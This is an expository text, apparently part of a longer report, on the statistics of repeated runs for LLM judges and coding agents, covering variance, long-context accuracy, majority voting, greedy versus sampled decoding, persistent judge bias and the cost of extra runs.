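AI agents allow tests on much longer inputs, because they write many responses in a row and reread everything so far each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents that try to fix software bugs, using 500 bugs and every combination of three open-weight models and two agent programs. Each combination ran ten times on each bug at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. The 60,000 runs averaged about 31 tool calls each.

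At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs with one of the agent programs, depending on the run. The solve rate was no steadier at temperature zero for any combination of model and program. For Qwen3-32B with the other program, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 percentage points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero made the solve rate less steady.

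Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often separated within the first few percent of their tokens. If a long context were the main cause, runs should usually separate late, after the agent has accumulated a long history. The early separation favours the view that the first near tie sends the agent down a different path, whatever the length of the context. But a few percent of a very long run can still be thousands of tokens, so the models may already have read a good deal by then.

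Some of the variation comes from outside the model. For example, a tool may take longer on one run than on another or return a slightly different message. Once two runs differ, the agent is reading different text in each, so later disagreements don't show how much repeated runs on the same input vary.

When a judge evaluates an agent, rerunning both the agent and the judge produces a spread in the final scores that combines the variation of both. To measure the judge's own run-to-run variance, an evaluator should save one recording of the agent's work and have the judge score it several times.

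### Accuracy on long texts

Long inputs make models less accurate in many tests, which is easily mistaken for poor repeatability. A judge that overlooks the same chapter on every run is biased, even if its scores are consistent.

Eltahir and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses by reading a whole novel at once. For comparison, the model used the row and column readings to find the most relevant blocks, then answered after reading only those blocks in their original order. This extract is about 9,000 tokens for a novel of median length. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly on novels that fit within its context window, the maximum input it can accept.

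| Model | Whole novel | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 49.4% | 67.1% |

All five models did better with the extract than with the whole novel, even though the novel included the extract. The gain was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, the two models that did best with whole novels. Today's largest commercial models may lose less. These questions have correct answers, but Yang and Jin found a similar pattern when GPT-4o rated novels. Its ratings agreed less with readers' ratings when it was given whole books.

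Failure to find single details did not cause the loss of accuracy. The researchers also planted sentences in novels, each pairing a word with a seven-digit number, and asked for the number. Qwen3-4B found 97.7% of the numbers when it read the whole text in one pass, as long as the text fit within its window of 262,000 tokens. If attention dispersion had weakened the signal from every detail at these lengths, the model should have missed many more. But a planted number is unusually easy to recognise, and the test recorded only whether the answer was right, so the margin could have narrowed without changing the answer.

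Accuracy on planted sentences fell to 45.5% when the text was longer than the model's context window. The test software kept only the beginning of the text, so the model never received most of the sentences it missed. A judge whose software silently shortens a long report in the same way could give the same score on every run without receiving the report's conclusions.

### Judging extracts instead of full texts

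Giving a judge an extract could make its scores more repeatable as well as more accurate. A shorter input has less irrelevant text to dilute the evidence and is less likely to be split during prefill. It may also lead to a shorter rationale. But the extract itself could vary between runs, because a rounding difference could decide between two almost equally relevant passages when only one fits.

This risk made no visible difference in the noise check by Eltahir and colleagues. Changing the batch size altered six of 225 answers when the model read selected blocks and five when it answered directly from the row and column scores. So few answers changed that the check could not have detected a modest effect. An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting the passages once and reusing them in every run.

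Extracts do not always improve accuracy. On LongBench v2, another set of questions about long texts, Qwen3-4B answered 35.9% correctly from extracts and 36.2% from the full text, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.6% correctly from extracts and 27.6% from the full text. Extracts may also leave out the right passage, as they often did in Spörer's study of annual reports. And a judge can't assess some qualities from a few passages, such as whether a novel's ending follows from its beginning.

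### An experiment that would isolate input length

To separate the effect of input length from other possible causes of inconsistent scores, an experimenter could test an open model on several versions of each item, for example with 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The rubric, question and evidence would stay the same, and only filler that should not affect the verdict would change. The filler should include neutral text, text that hints at a different score and text that repeats the evidence. Trimming naturally long documents would be more realistic than padding short ones, but someone would have to check that the cuts removed no evidence.

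Each version needs several runs with different batch sizes and different neighbouring requests, because on an otherwise idle machine all runs would probably be identical at every length. The experimenter should compare runs only with other runs of the same version. Padding alone can change an answer, so a difference between the 2,000-token and 8,000-token versions would not by itself mean that either is unstable.

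The output has to stay constant too, most simply by having the judge write only its score. To study scores that follow a rationale, the experimenter can save one rationale for each item and feed it to the model token by token on every run, regardless of what the model would have written. Khan and Kumar R used this technique, known as teacher forcing, to compare logits at the same position in two runs. Further runs in which the judge writes its own rationale would then show how much variation the writing adds.

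On every run, the experimenter would record the score, the margin between the top two scores and how far that margin moved from one run to the next. The competing explanations predict different results as the input grows:

| Explanation | Typical margin | Movement between runs | Flips when the judge writes only a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dispersion weakens the evidence | Narrows | Stays the same | Increase |
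| Longer sums or more prefill pieces add rounding error | Stays the same | Grows | Increase |
| Longer rationales diverge more often | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stay the same |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the recorded margins and movements would show how much each contributes. The average score also needs tracking, because if it drifts as the filler grows, the added text is biasing the judge. A change in the flip rate may then only mean that the items have moved closer to or further from a boundary between two scores.

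Detecting an effect of length by counting flips alone would take many items because flips are rare. Suppose two runs disagree on 2% of items at the shortest length and 4% at the longest. An experiment with different items at each length would need about 1,100 items per length for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Using the same items at every length should reduce that number somewhat. Margins are more informative because every item has one, even if its verdict never changes.

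Users of a closed judge could run a weaker version of this test. They could request only a score and alternate short and long versions of each item, so that both run under similar server loads. If the service returns log probabilities, they could also record the margin. With models that always reason before answering, users cannot fix the output length, but they can choose the lowest reasoning effort and record how many tokens each run used. If scores for long inputs flip more often only when those inputs also produce more reasoning, output length is the more likely cause.

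## The statistics of averaging repeated scores

An evaluator can average repeated runs without knowing whether long inputs, long rationales or something else made the scores vary. Averaging five runs cuts the random error in a single item's score by more than half, but it barely improves the average over a whole benchmark and does not reduce errors that recur on every run.

### What k runs buy for one item

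The score from any one run is the sum of three parts:

score = correct score + judge bias + run error

The judge bias is the same every time, while the run error changes and averages out to zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of the run error. If the errors of k runs are independent, their variances add up to kσ². Averaging divides the total by k, which divides its variance by k² and leaves σ²/k. The standard error, the typical distance between the average of k runs and the judge's long-run average, is the square root of that:

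SE = σ / √k

With σ = 0.5, five runs reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.22. Halving it again takes four times as many runs, or 20.

Run errors may not be independent. Requests sent within seconds of one another can meet the same server load or reuse the same stored results, so their errors may lean the same way. If any two runs have errors with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

SE = σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

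Adding runs shrinks only the term divided by k, so the error never falls below σ√ρ. The table shows the typical error for σ = 0.5, first with independent runs, then with a correlation of 0.2, and finally with independent runs from a judge that scores the item 0.4 points too high.

| Runs | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Judge bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
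| 20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

If the scores from repeated runs have a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of them reduces the variance no more than averaging five independent scores would. Spreading the runs over several hours should lower the correlation, but it won't reduce the judge's bias.

### Errors that every run shares

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the loss from correlation as a number of effective votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can't exceed 1/ρ. Nine models from seven families, all at temperature zero, judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed,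 they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the exact reduction in variance only if every judge's errors have the same variance. Repeated runs of one judge meet this condition because they use the same model and prompt. For the same reason, their errors against the correct answer should be even more correlated than those of nine different models.

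*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. The simulated judges were three models with four wordings of the prompt, and each combination scored every text five times. The choice of prompt and model accounted for 72% of the error that changes how the texts rank, and individual runs accounted for 28%. Repeating one combination can only reduce the 28%. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between texts. Five runs raised it from 0.74 to 0.78, and unlimited runs would raise it to 0.80. Four calls split between two prompts and two models gave 0.88.

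Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in real verdicts. When its judge reclassified the same items at temperature zero, chance-corrected agreement with the first run was at least 0.90. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, agreement fell to about 0.7. Averaging repeated runs of either prompt would have left most of that disagreement in place.

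Different prompts and models can still share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated models, and averaging over all of them did not remove it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a real bias by constructing short science answers whose correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 of them against ten-point checklists. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its totals were too high by 0.46 points on average. More runs would not reduce this excess, and an evaluator can detect it only by comparing verdicts with known correct marks.

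### Averages over a benchmark

A benchmark average is also uncertain because a different selection of items would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the average into these two sources. For N items with k runs each, it is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / N

where σ_b is the spread between items and σ_w the spread between runs on the same item. Suppose σ_b is 2 points and σ_w is 0.5.

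| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run each | 200 | 0.146 |
| 200 items, five runs each | 1,000 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 items, one run each | 1,000 | 0.065 |

Even unlimited runs on the 200 items would leave an error of 0.141. New items cost more than repeated runs because someone has to find or write them. In this example, though, a second run per item is better value only if preparing a new item costs more than 32 times as much as one judge call, which can happen when people must write and check a reference answer for each long report.

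The variance between runs can also exceed the variance between items. In Miller's example of pass-or-fail items whose chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is twice as large, and averaging four runs per item halves the total variance. Judges at temperature zero usually vary much less between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard implies a run variance of about 0.025, while the total variance for a candidate that wins half its comparisons is about 0.25. Averaging could therefore reduce the standard error by only about 5%.

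Repetition is more useful for comparing two similar systems on the same items. Hard items lower both systems' scores, so much of the spread between items cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two systems' underlying scores in the 200-item example have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.067 with one run per item and 0.050 with five.

This gain depends on comparing the systems item by item. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) consider two versions of a model that both answer about half the questions correctly but get different results on 10% of them. Only those 10% are evidence of which version is better, and treating the two accuracies as independent would overstate the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of 2.2.

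*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models question by question and found that variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation between questions. But the models were answering questions rather than judging, mostly at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On a test of code understanding, variation between questions made up most of the noise at a temperature of 0.2, and the total was about the same as at 0.8.

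The choice of prompts mattered more than run-to-run variance for Ayyagari's judges at temperature zero, even in item-by-item comparisons. With Gemini, run-to-run variance alone would have left three of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard unresolved, compared with six for the choice of prompts.

If the only aim is to reproduce a score on a fixed set of items, the spread between items doesn't matter. The benchmark average in the example would then vary between single runs by 0.5/√200, or 0.035 points. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, found that three repeats at temperature zero were usually enough to predict a repeated benchmark average to within a range of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. That range doesn't account for how the score would change with new questions.

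Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile when a decision depends on an individual score, or when two similar systems have close scores and run-to-run variance makes up much of the uncertainty. For an ordinary benchmark average, adding more items should come first. If judge bias is suspected, the priority should be comparing the judge's scores with human-checked answers.

An evaluator can also concentrate the runs on unstable items. The standard error is equal across items when each item's number of runs is proportional to its run variance, so an item with twice the standard deviation needs four times as many runs. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) reached the same worst-case error with about half as many calls this way. But their method first used about 20 runs per item to estimate the variances, which is more than most evaluators would pay for in total.

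### Majority votes on pairwise verdicts

For verdicts such as "A" or "B", the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. If each run gives the judge's usual verdict with probability p, three runs give it as their majority when all three or exactly two agree on it:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run independently gives the usual verdict with probability p = 0.7, the probability that at least two of three runs give it is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. The first term is the probability that all three do, and the second is the probability that exactly two do. For any odd number of runs k, the calculation adds the probabilities of every result in which more than half the runs give the usual verdict.

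| Chance of usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps least when the judge's verdicts are close to evenly split. The 70% row is realistic for a comparison with inconsistent verdicts. At that rate, two runs would disagree 42% of the time, close to the 40% that Ayyagari measured on the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed between runs. On most comparisons Gemini's verdict never changed, and voting would rarely have altered the result.

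If a coin toss breaks ties, an even number of runs wastes one. Two runs give the usual verdict 70% of the time, the same as one run, and four do no better than three.

Majority voting over repeated runs makes a judge more consistent, but it also makes the judge wrong more often on items where its usual verdict is wrong. If a judge picks the worse of two texts 70% of the time, a single run is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of 11 runs is right only 8% of the time.

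### Mean, median and majority for integer scores

For integer scores, the choice between mean, median and majority depends on what the score is for. Suppose a judge gives a text a 7 on 70% of runs and an 8 on the rest. Over many runs, the mean approaches 7.3, while the median and the most common score both settle on 7. Across sets of five runs, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.20 points and the median has one of 0.37, because the median is always either 7 or 8.

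If the judge gives 7 and 8 equally often, the median of any odd number of runs is also equally likely to be 7 or 8. The mean approaches 7.5 as the number of runs grows, which correctly represents a text on the boundary. But if the evaluator then rounds the mean to a whole number, or applies a pass mark of 7.5, the result is again a coin flip.

A stray result affects the median and the majority less than the mean. If three runs give 7, 7 and 2, perhaps because the software misread one output, the mean is 5.3 and the median is 7. For yes-or-no decisions, the median of three is the same as a majority vote. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses this method to combine three different judges, because the mean of two passes and a fail is a value that no judge gave. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 have no majority, but their median is 7.

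The mean is useful for ranking texts because it can separate those that share the same most common score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) calculated these summaries from the probability a judge assigned to each score from 1 to 9, without repeating any runs. They tested how often the better of two texts got the higher score, counting a tie as half right.

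| Summary of the score probabilities | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Rounded mean | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Rounding the mean removes most of its advantage, which suggests that the fractions carry useful information about small differences in quality. The most probable score, which greedy decoding returns, did worst for both models.

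These results come from judges that gave a score without explaining it first. When GPT-4o wrote its reasoning before scoring, the spread of its score probabilities on the same benchmark fell by more than half. Those probabilities reflect only one of the lines of reasoning the judge might have written.

### What an average of greedy runs estimates

Averaging many runs at temperature 1 also estimates the probability-weighted mean score, but averaging greedy runs does not. Suppose a judge gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%. Runs at temperature 1 will average about 7.4. With greedy decoding, the judge outputs "7" every time unless a disturbance on the server overcomes the 0.4 difference between the two logits, so the average will be almost exactly 7 regardless of the number of runs.

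The table shows how often greedy runs would return an 8 on two servers. It assumes that disturbances to the margin are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on one server and 0.1 on the other. Real logits move in steps, so the exact figures would differ.

| Margin of "7" over "8" | Model's probability of "8" | Greedy 8s, disturbance of 0.05 | Greedy 8s, disturbance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
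| 0.02 | 49.5% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 0% | under 0.01% |

The model's probability of an 8 falls by less than ten percentage points from the first row to the last, but the share of greedy runs that score 8 falls to almost nothing. In the middle row, the same model with the same probabilities would average 7.02 on one server and 7.16 on the other. An average of greedy runs therefore estimates how often server disturbances change the top token, and it could shift if the provider changed its hardware.

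This also limits what averaging can achieve at temperature zero. In Miller's pass-or-fail example, an item with a 60% chance of passing at temperature 1 always passes at temperature zero, and one with a 40% chance always fails. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at either temperature, but averaging repeated runs can remove up to two-thirds of it at temperature 1 and none at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

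Sampling makes single scores noisier, so the advice suits evaluators who can run the judge several times. The sycophancy judge in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* gave far more variable scores at temperature 1 than at zero, but its five-run averages had the same rank correlation with the true level, about 0.88, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The test left out close calls, so it could not show whether sampling helps or hurts on those.

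If a service returns token probabilities and the judge gives its score first, one run is enough to calculate the mean score. Server disturbances change these probabilities only slightly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five hosted models that return a probability with their decision. The average change in probability was at most 0.039 for every model, and four of the five made the same decision both times on all 50 comparisons.

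### Why three identical runs prove little

Evaluators often check a judge by running it three times and seeing whether the scores match. Suppose an item gets its less common verdict on 10% of runs. The chance that three runs all agree is

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so the item will look perfectly stable 73% of the time. It will still look stable in 59% of five-run checks and 35% of ten-run checks. A 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement takes 29 runs. Even an item on which the judge is evenly split will give three identical verdicts a quarter of the time.

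Testing several items helps, but small samples can still miss the unstable ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 cases from the Thai bar exam three times each at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.998, and the study calls it effectively deterministic. If a tenth of all cases flipped on 10% of runs, a check of this size would have a 66% chance of finding no flips.

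A high alpha can also come from a varied set of texts. If repeated scores typically differ from their average by 0.5 points, alpha will be about 0.94 when the texts' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.5 when that standard deviation is 0.5 points. A judge tested on essays ranging from terrible to excellent will therefore seem more reliable than the same judge tested on essays of similar quality.

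An evaluator can estimate how often a judge flips overall from many items with only two runs of each, because the expected pairwise flip rate is the same for two runs as for ten. Confirming that a particular verdict is stable requires either many runs of that item or checking its margin.

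## Experiments on averaging, and what the extra runs cost

Experiments on LLM judges show that repeated runs make verdicts steadier and can make them more accurate. Most of the gain comes from the second and third runs. Repeated runs are expensive when the input is long, but many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which can cut the cost of five runs by about 70%.

### How many votes settle a verdict

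In *The Coin Flip Judge* (June 2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, including coding, maths, ethics and role play. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored each answer on its own.

On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same task. The median across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight tasks on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority.

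Yagubyan then drew random subsets of the 50 verdicts and checked how often a subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time.

| Tasks | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a majority flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a majority flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The paper's abstract mentions 15 votes for volatile tasks directly after the 95% target, but on those tasks 15 votes reach only 90%.

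The volatile group needs so many votes because a few of its tasks have nearly even splits. If every task in the group had exactly the average flip rate of 23.6%, 15 independent votes would recover the majority answer almost 99% of the time. When the split is nearly even, the 50-vote reference is itself unreliable. If a judge picks one answer 55% of the time, about a quarter of 50-vote majorities will be for the other answer.

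The 11-vote figure applies to temperature 1, where sampling causes most of the flips. At temperature zero, a single verdict already matched the majority of ten runs about 95% of the time, averaged over the two judges. Yagubyan still recommends at least ten runs at temperature zero, a number based on the curve for temperature 1. Most tasks need fewer than ten, but those with the closest verdicts need more. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the 29 tasks, and on one of them half its runs disagreed with the most common verdict.

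Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would then change its verdict, even if it always gave the same verdict on an unchanged prompt. The test at temperature zero repeated the same comparison, so the server may not have caused all the changed verdicts there.

Even with 50 votes per task from each judge, the two judges' majorities differed on seven of the 29 tasks. Rewording the prompt changed the majority in five of 20 cases. A settled majority doesn't mean one answer is noticeably better. GPT-4o mini's average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points, while a single score typically varied by 0.6 points between runs. Each answer would need about 80 scores for a gap that small to be twice its standard error.

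### Accuracy gained from repeated scores

Steadier verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, so Lail and Markham (2026) measured accuracy in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test for judges that provides four answers to each question, one of them known to be the best. The judge ran at temperature 1, wrote a short explanation and scored each answer from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if the best answer had a higher average score than each of the others.

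| Judge | 1 run per answer | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For all three models, three runs gave about 70% of the improvement that eight runs gave.

Much of the improvement may come from breaking ties. When GPT-5.4 gave each answer one whole-number score, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, which counted as an error. Averaging eight scores reduced that to 4.5%. If every tie were between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss decided it, GPT-5.4's accuracy would be about 82% with one run and 84% with eight, so averaging would add two percentage points instead of ten. That is the most favourable assumption for a single run, and the real figure is unknown. Breaking ties is still useful for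 ranking similar texts, but it matters less when a judge decides whether one text passes.

Other changes improved accuracy for less money. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt about what to look for, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are valid. This raised GPT-5.4's single-run accuracy by three points at almost no cost. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one run of GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate. Eight runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% accuracy for 1.3 times the cost.

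The texts in this test averaged only 576 tokens, and Lail and Markham say they don't know how the gains would change with longer ones.

### One greedy run or several sampled runs

Evaluators who can set the temperature can choose between one greedy run and several sampled ones. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared these options using three open models that checked whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The table adds Lail and Markham's results for GPT-5.4. The tests differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

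| Judge | One greedy run | One sampled run | Several sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% (3 runs) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.3% | 69.8% | 72.3% (3 runs) |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% (3 runs) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% (8 runs) |

Haldar and Hockenmaier offer weak evidence for their conclusion that turning off sampling makes a judge less accurate. One greedy run was 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than one sampled run, and sampled runs differed from one another by about as much. The majority vote was more accurate than the greedy run by a larger margin, 1.4 to 3.0 points.

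A larger test also found that sampling had little effect on the accuracy of single runs. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran two open models ten times at each of several temperatures on 350 MT-Bench questions with human verdicts. They tried three kinds of judging, each with and without written reasoning. Raising the temperature from 0.01 (nearly greedy) to 1 changed agreement with the human verdicts by at most two percentage points. Consistency between runs fell in all 12 combinations of model, kind of judging and use of reasoning, in one case from 0.94 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For someone who can pay for only one run, a low temperature therefore makes the result more repeatable with little or no loss of accuracy.

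At temperature 0.01, judges that wrote out their reasoning were also less consistent in every comparison than judges that did not. This supports the idea that long rationales, as well as long inputs, make verdicts unstable.

Written reasoning could also explain why a vote can beat greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows a single line of argument. If that argument leads to the wrong verdict but most other plausible ones lead to the right verdict, a vote over sampled runs will correct the error. When the judge writes only its verdict, there is no argument to vary, so a majority vote over many samples will settle on the verdict that greedy decoding would have given in one run.

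Averaging eight runs at temperature zero also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy, from 72.5% to 77.1%, about half the gain from eight runs at temperature 1. Lail and Markham suggest that the temperature-zero runs varied because of floating-point differences on the servers. On a deterministic server, the runs would be identical, so averaging them would not improve accuracy.

### Steady scores that remain wrong

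For *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

The Portuguese scores were already quite repeatable. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. The typical standard deviation between runs was about 43 points. Even after averaging three runs, the judges' scores typically differed from the human marks by about 191 points. Given these figures, the error would be about 194 points with one run and 189 with unlimited runs.

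A small number of human marks helped far more. When Sunkavalli shifted each judge's scores to match the average mark on ten essays that people had scored, the typical error fell to 167 points. With 100 such essays, it was 160. This test was not planned in advance, so the evidence is more tentative. The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and they also contain errors. Two trained raters had independently marked each English essay. In three of the four sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between the two raters.

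Repeated runs can also be misleading if the provider changes the model between them, because the average then combines scores from two different judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, three times the typical variation between runs.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how the balance of bias and variance changes as runs accumulate. Their models scored their own answers to maths, programming and puzzle problems. For a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer, let p be the probability that the incorrect answer scores at least as high as the correct one. The researchers split this error into two parts:

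p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the judge's average score is higher for the correct answer, p and both terms approach 0 as runs accumulate. If it is higher for the incorrect answer, p approaches 1, so the variance approaches 0 but the squared bias grows.

In their main method, Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score answers in random groups of four, then averaged each answer's scores over repeated rounds. Going from 10 to 20 rounds reduced the variance by 19% to 28% and changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the error, and they estimate that it would account for 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

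These proportions may be lower for judges that score other models' answers, because a model that makes a mistake may also fail to notice it when judging. When the larger GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the share of misranked pairs fell from 17% to 7% on maths and from 23% to 13% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B was also more capable, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to using a different model as the judge.

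Changing what the judge reads can also correct errors that repetition leaves in place. One incorrect maths solution assumed that three numbers were greater than 1, although the problem required only that they be positive. The judge gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 runs when scoring it alone, so averaging would not have corrected the score. When the judge scored it in random groups with three other solutions, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs. In one of these runs, the judge compared the different final answers and found the unjustified assumption. However, putting four long documents in one prompt would make the input about four times as long.

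### Scores weighted by token probabilities

An evaluator who can see the probabilities of the possible scores can compute their average from a single run:

weighted score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

The variable s ranges over the permitted scores, and p(s) is the probability of that score's token. Dividing by the total excludes any probability the model gave to other tokens. If the probabilities are 60% for "7" and 40% for "8", an average of 20 sampled scores has a typical error of 0.11, while the weighted score is exactly 7.4 after one run.

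Wang and colleagues found that the weighted mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges and set-ups. In 30 of 40 cases using the mean, judges that scored immediately were more accurate than judges that reasoned first. For a judge that reasons first, an evaluator could sample several arguments and average their weighted scores, but this would bring back most of the cost of repeated runs.

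When a model does not provide probabilities, evaluators usually sample it repeatedly instead. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe how G-Eval, a 2023 evaluation method, took 20 samples from GPT-4 at temperature 1 to get a range of scores for each text.

Many closed models still don't provide token probabilities, or do so only in some settings. OpenAI, for example, returns them for its newer models only when reasoning is off. One likely reason is that probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does, so a competitor could use them to train an imitation with fewer requests. Another possible reason is that they are less informative when a model reasons first, since the reasoning may have settled the score before the model writes it. Providers rarely explain the restriction, so both reasons are unconfirmed.

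### The price of k runs

Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens. If a judge reads I tokens at price a per token and writes O tokens at price b, then k separate runs cost

C = k × (I·a + O·b)

If the service keeps the key-value cache from the first run, later runs can reuse it at a fraction c of the normal input price:

C = I·a × (1 + (k − 1)·c) + k·O·b

Suppose a judge reads 100,000 tokens and writes 500, at assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One run costs $0.20 for input and $0.005 for output, or $0.205 in total. Five runs, the minimum Ayyagari recommends, cost about $1.03. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, each run after the first adds $0.025, and five runs cost about $0.31.

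Lail and Markham list the spring 2026 prices of five models. The table applies these prices to the same example, again on the assumption that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | One run | Five runs | Five runs with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $0.31 | $1.54 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $0.26 | $1.29 | $0.39 |
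| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $0.10 | $0.51 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $0.08 | $0.39 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.03 |

Prices and discounts change often, so the formula needs current ones when planning an evaluation. Some providers also charge extra to store the input. A 25% surcharge on the first reading would raise the cost of five cached runs in the $2 example from $0.31 to about $0.36.

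Caching does not lower the price of output, which matters for judges that reason at length. If each run also produced 5,000 reasoning tokens, billed as output, five cached runs would cost about $0.56, half of it for output.

Some services can return several answers to one request and charge for the input only once. Lail and Markham used this option, so eight runs cost them five times as much as one. Their inputs were short, and output made up more than half the cost of a run. With 100,000 input tokens at the example prices, eight answers to one request would cost $0.24, 17% more than a single answer.

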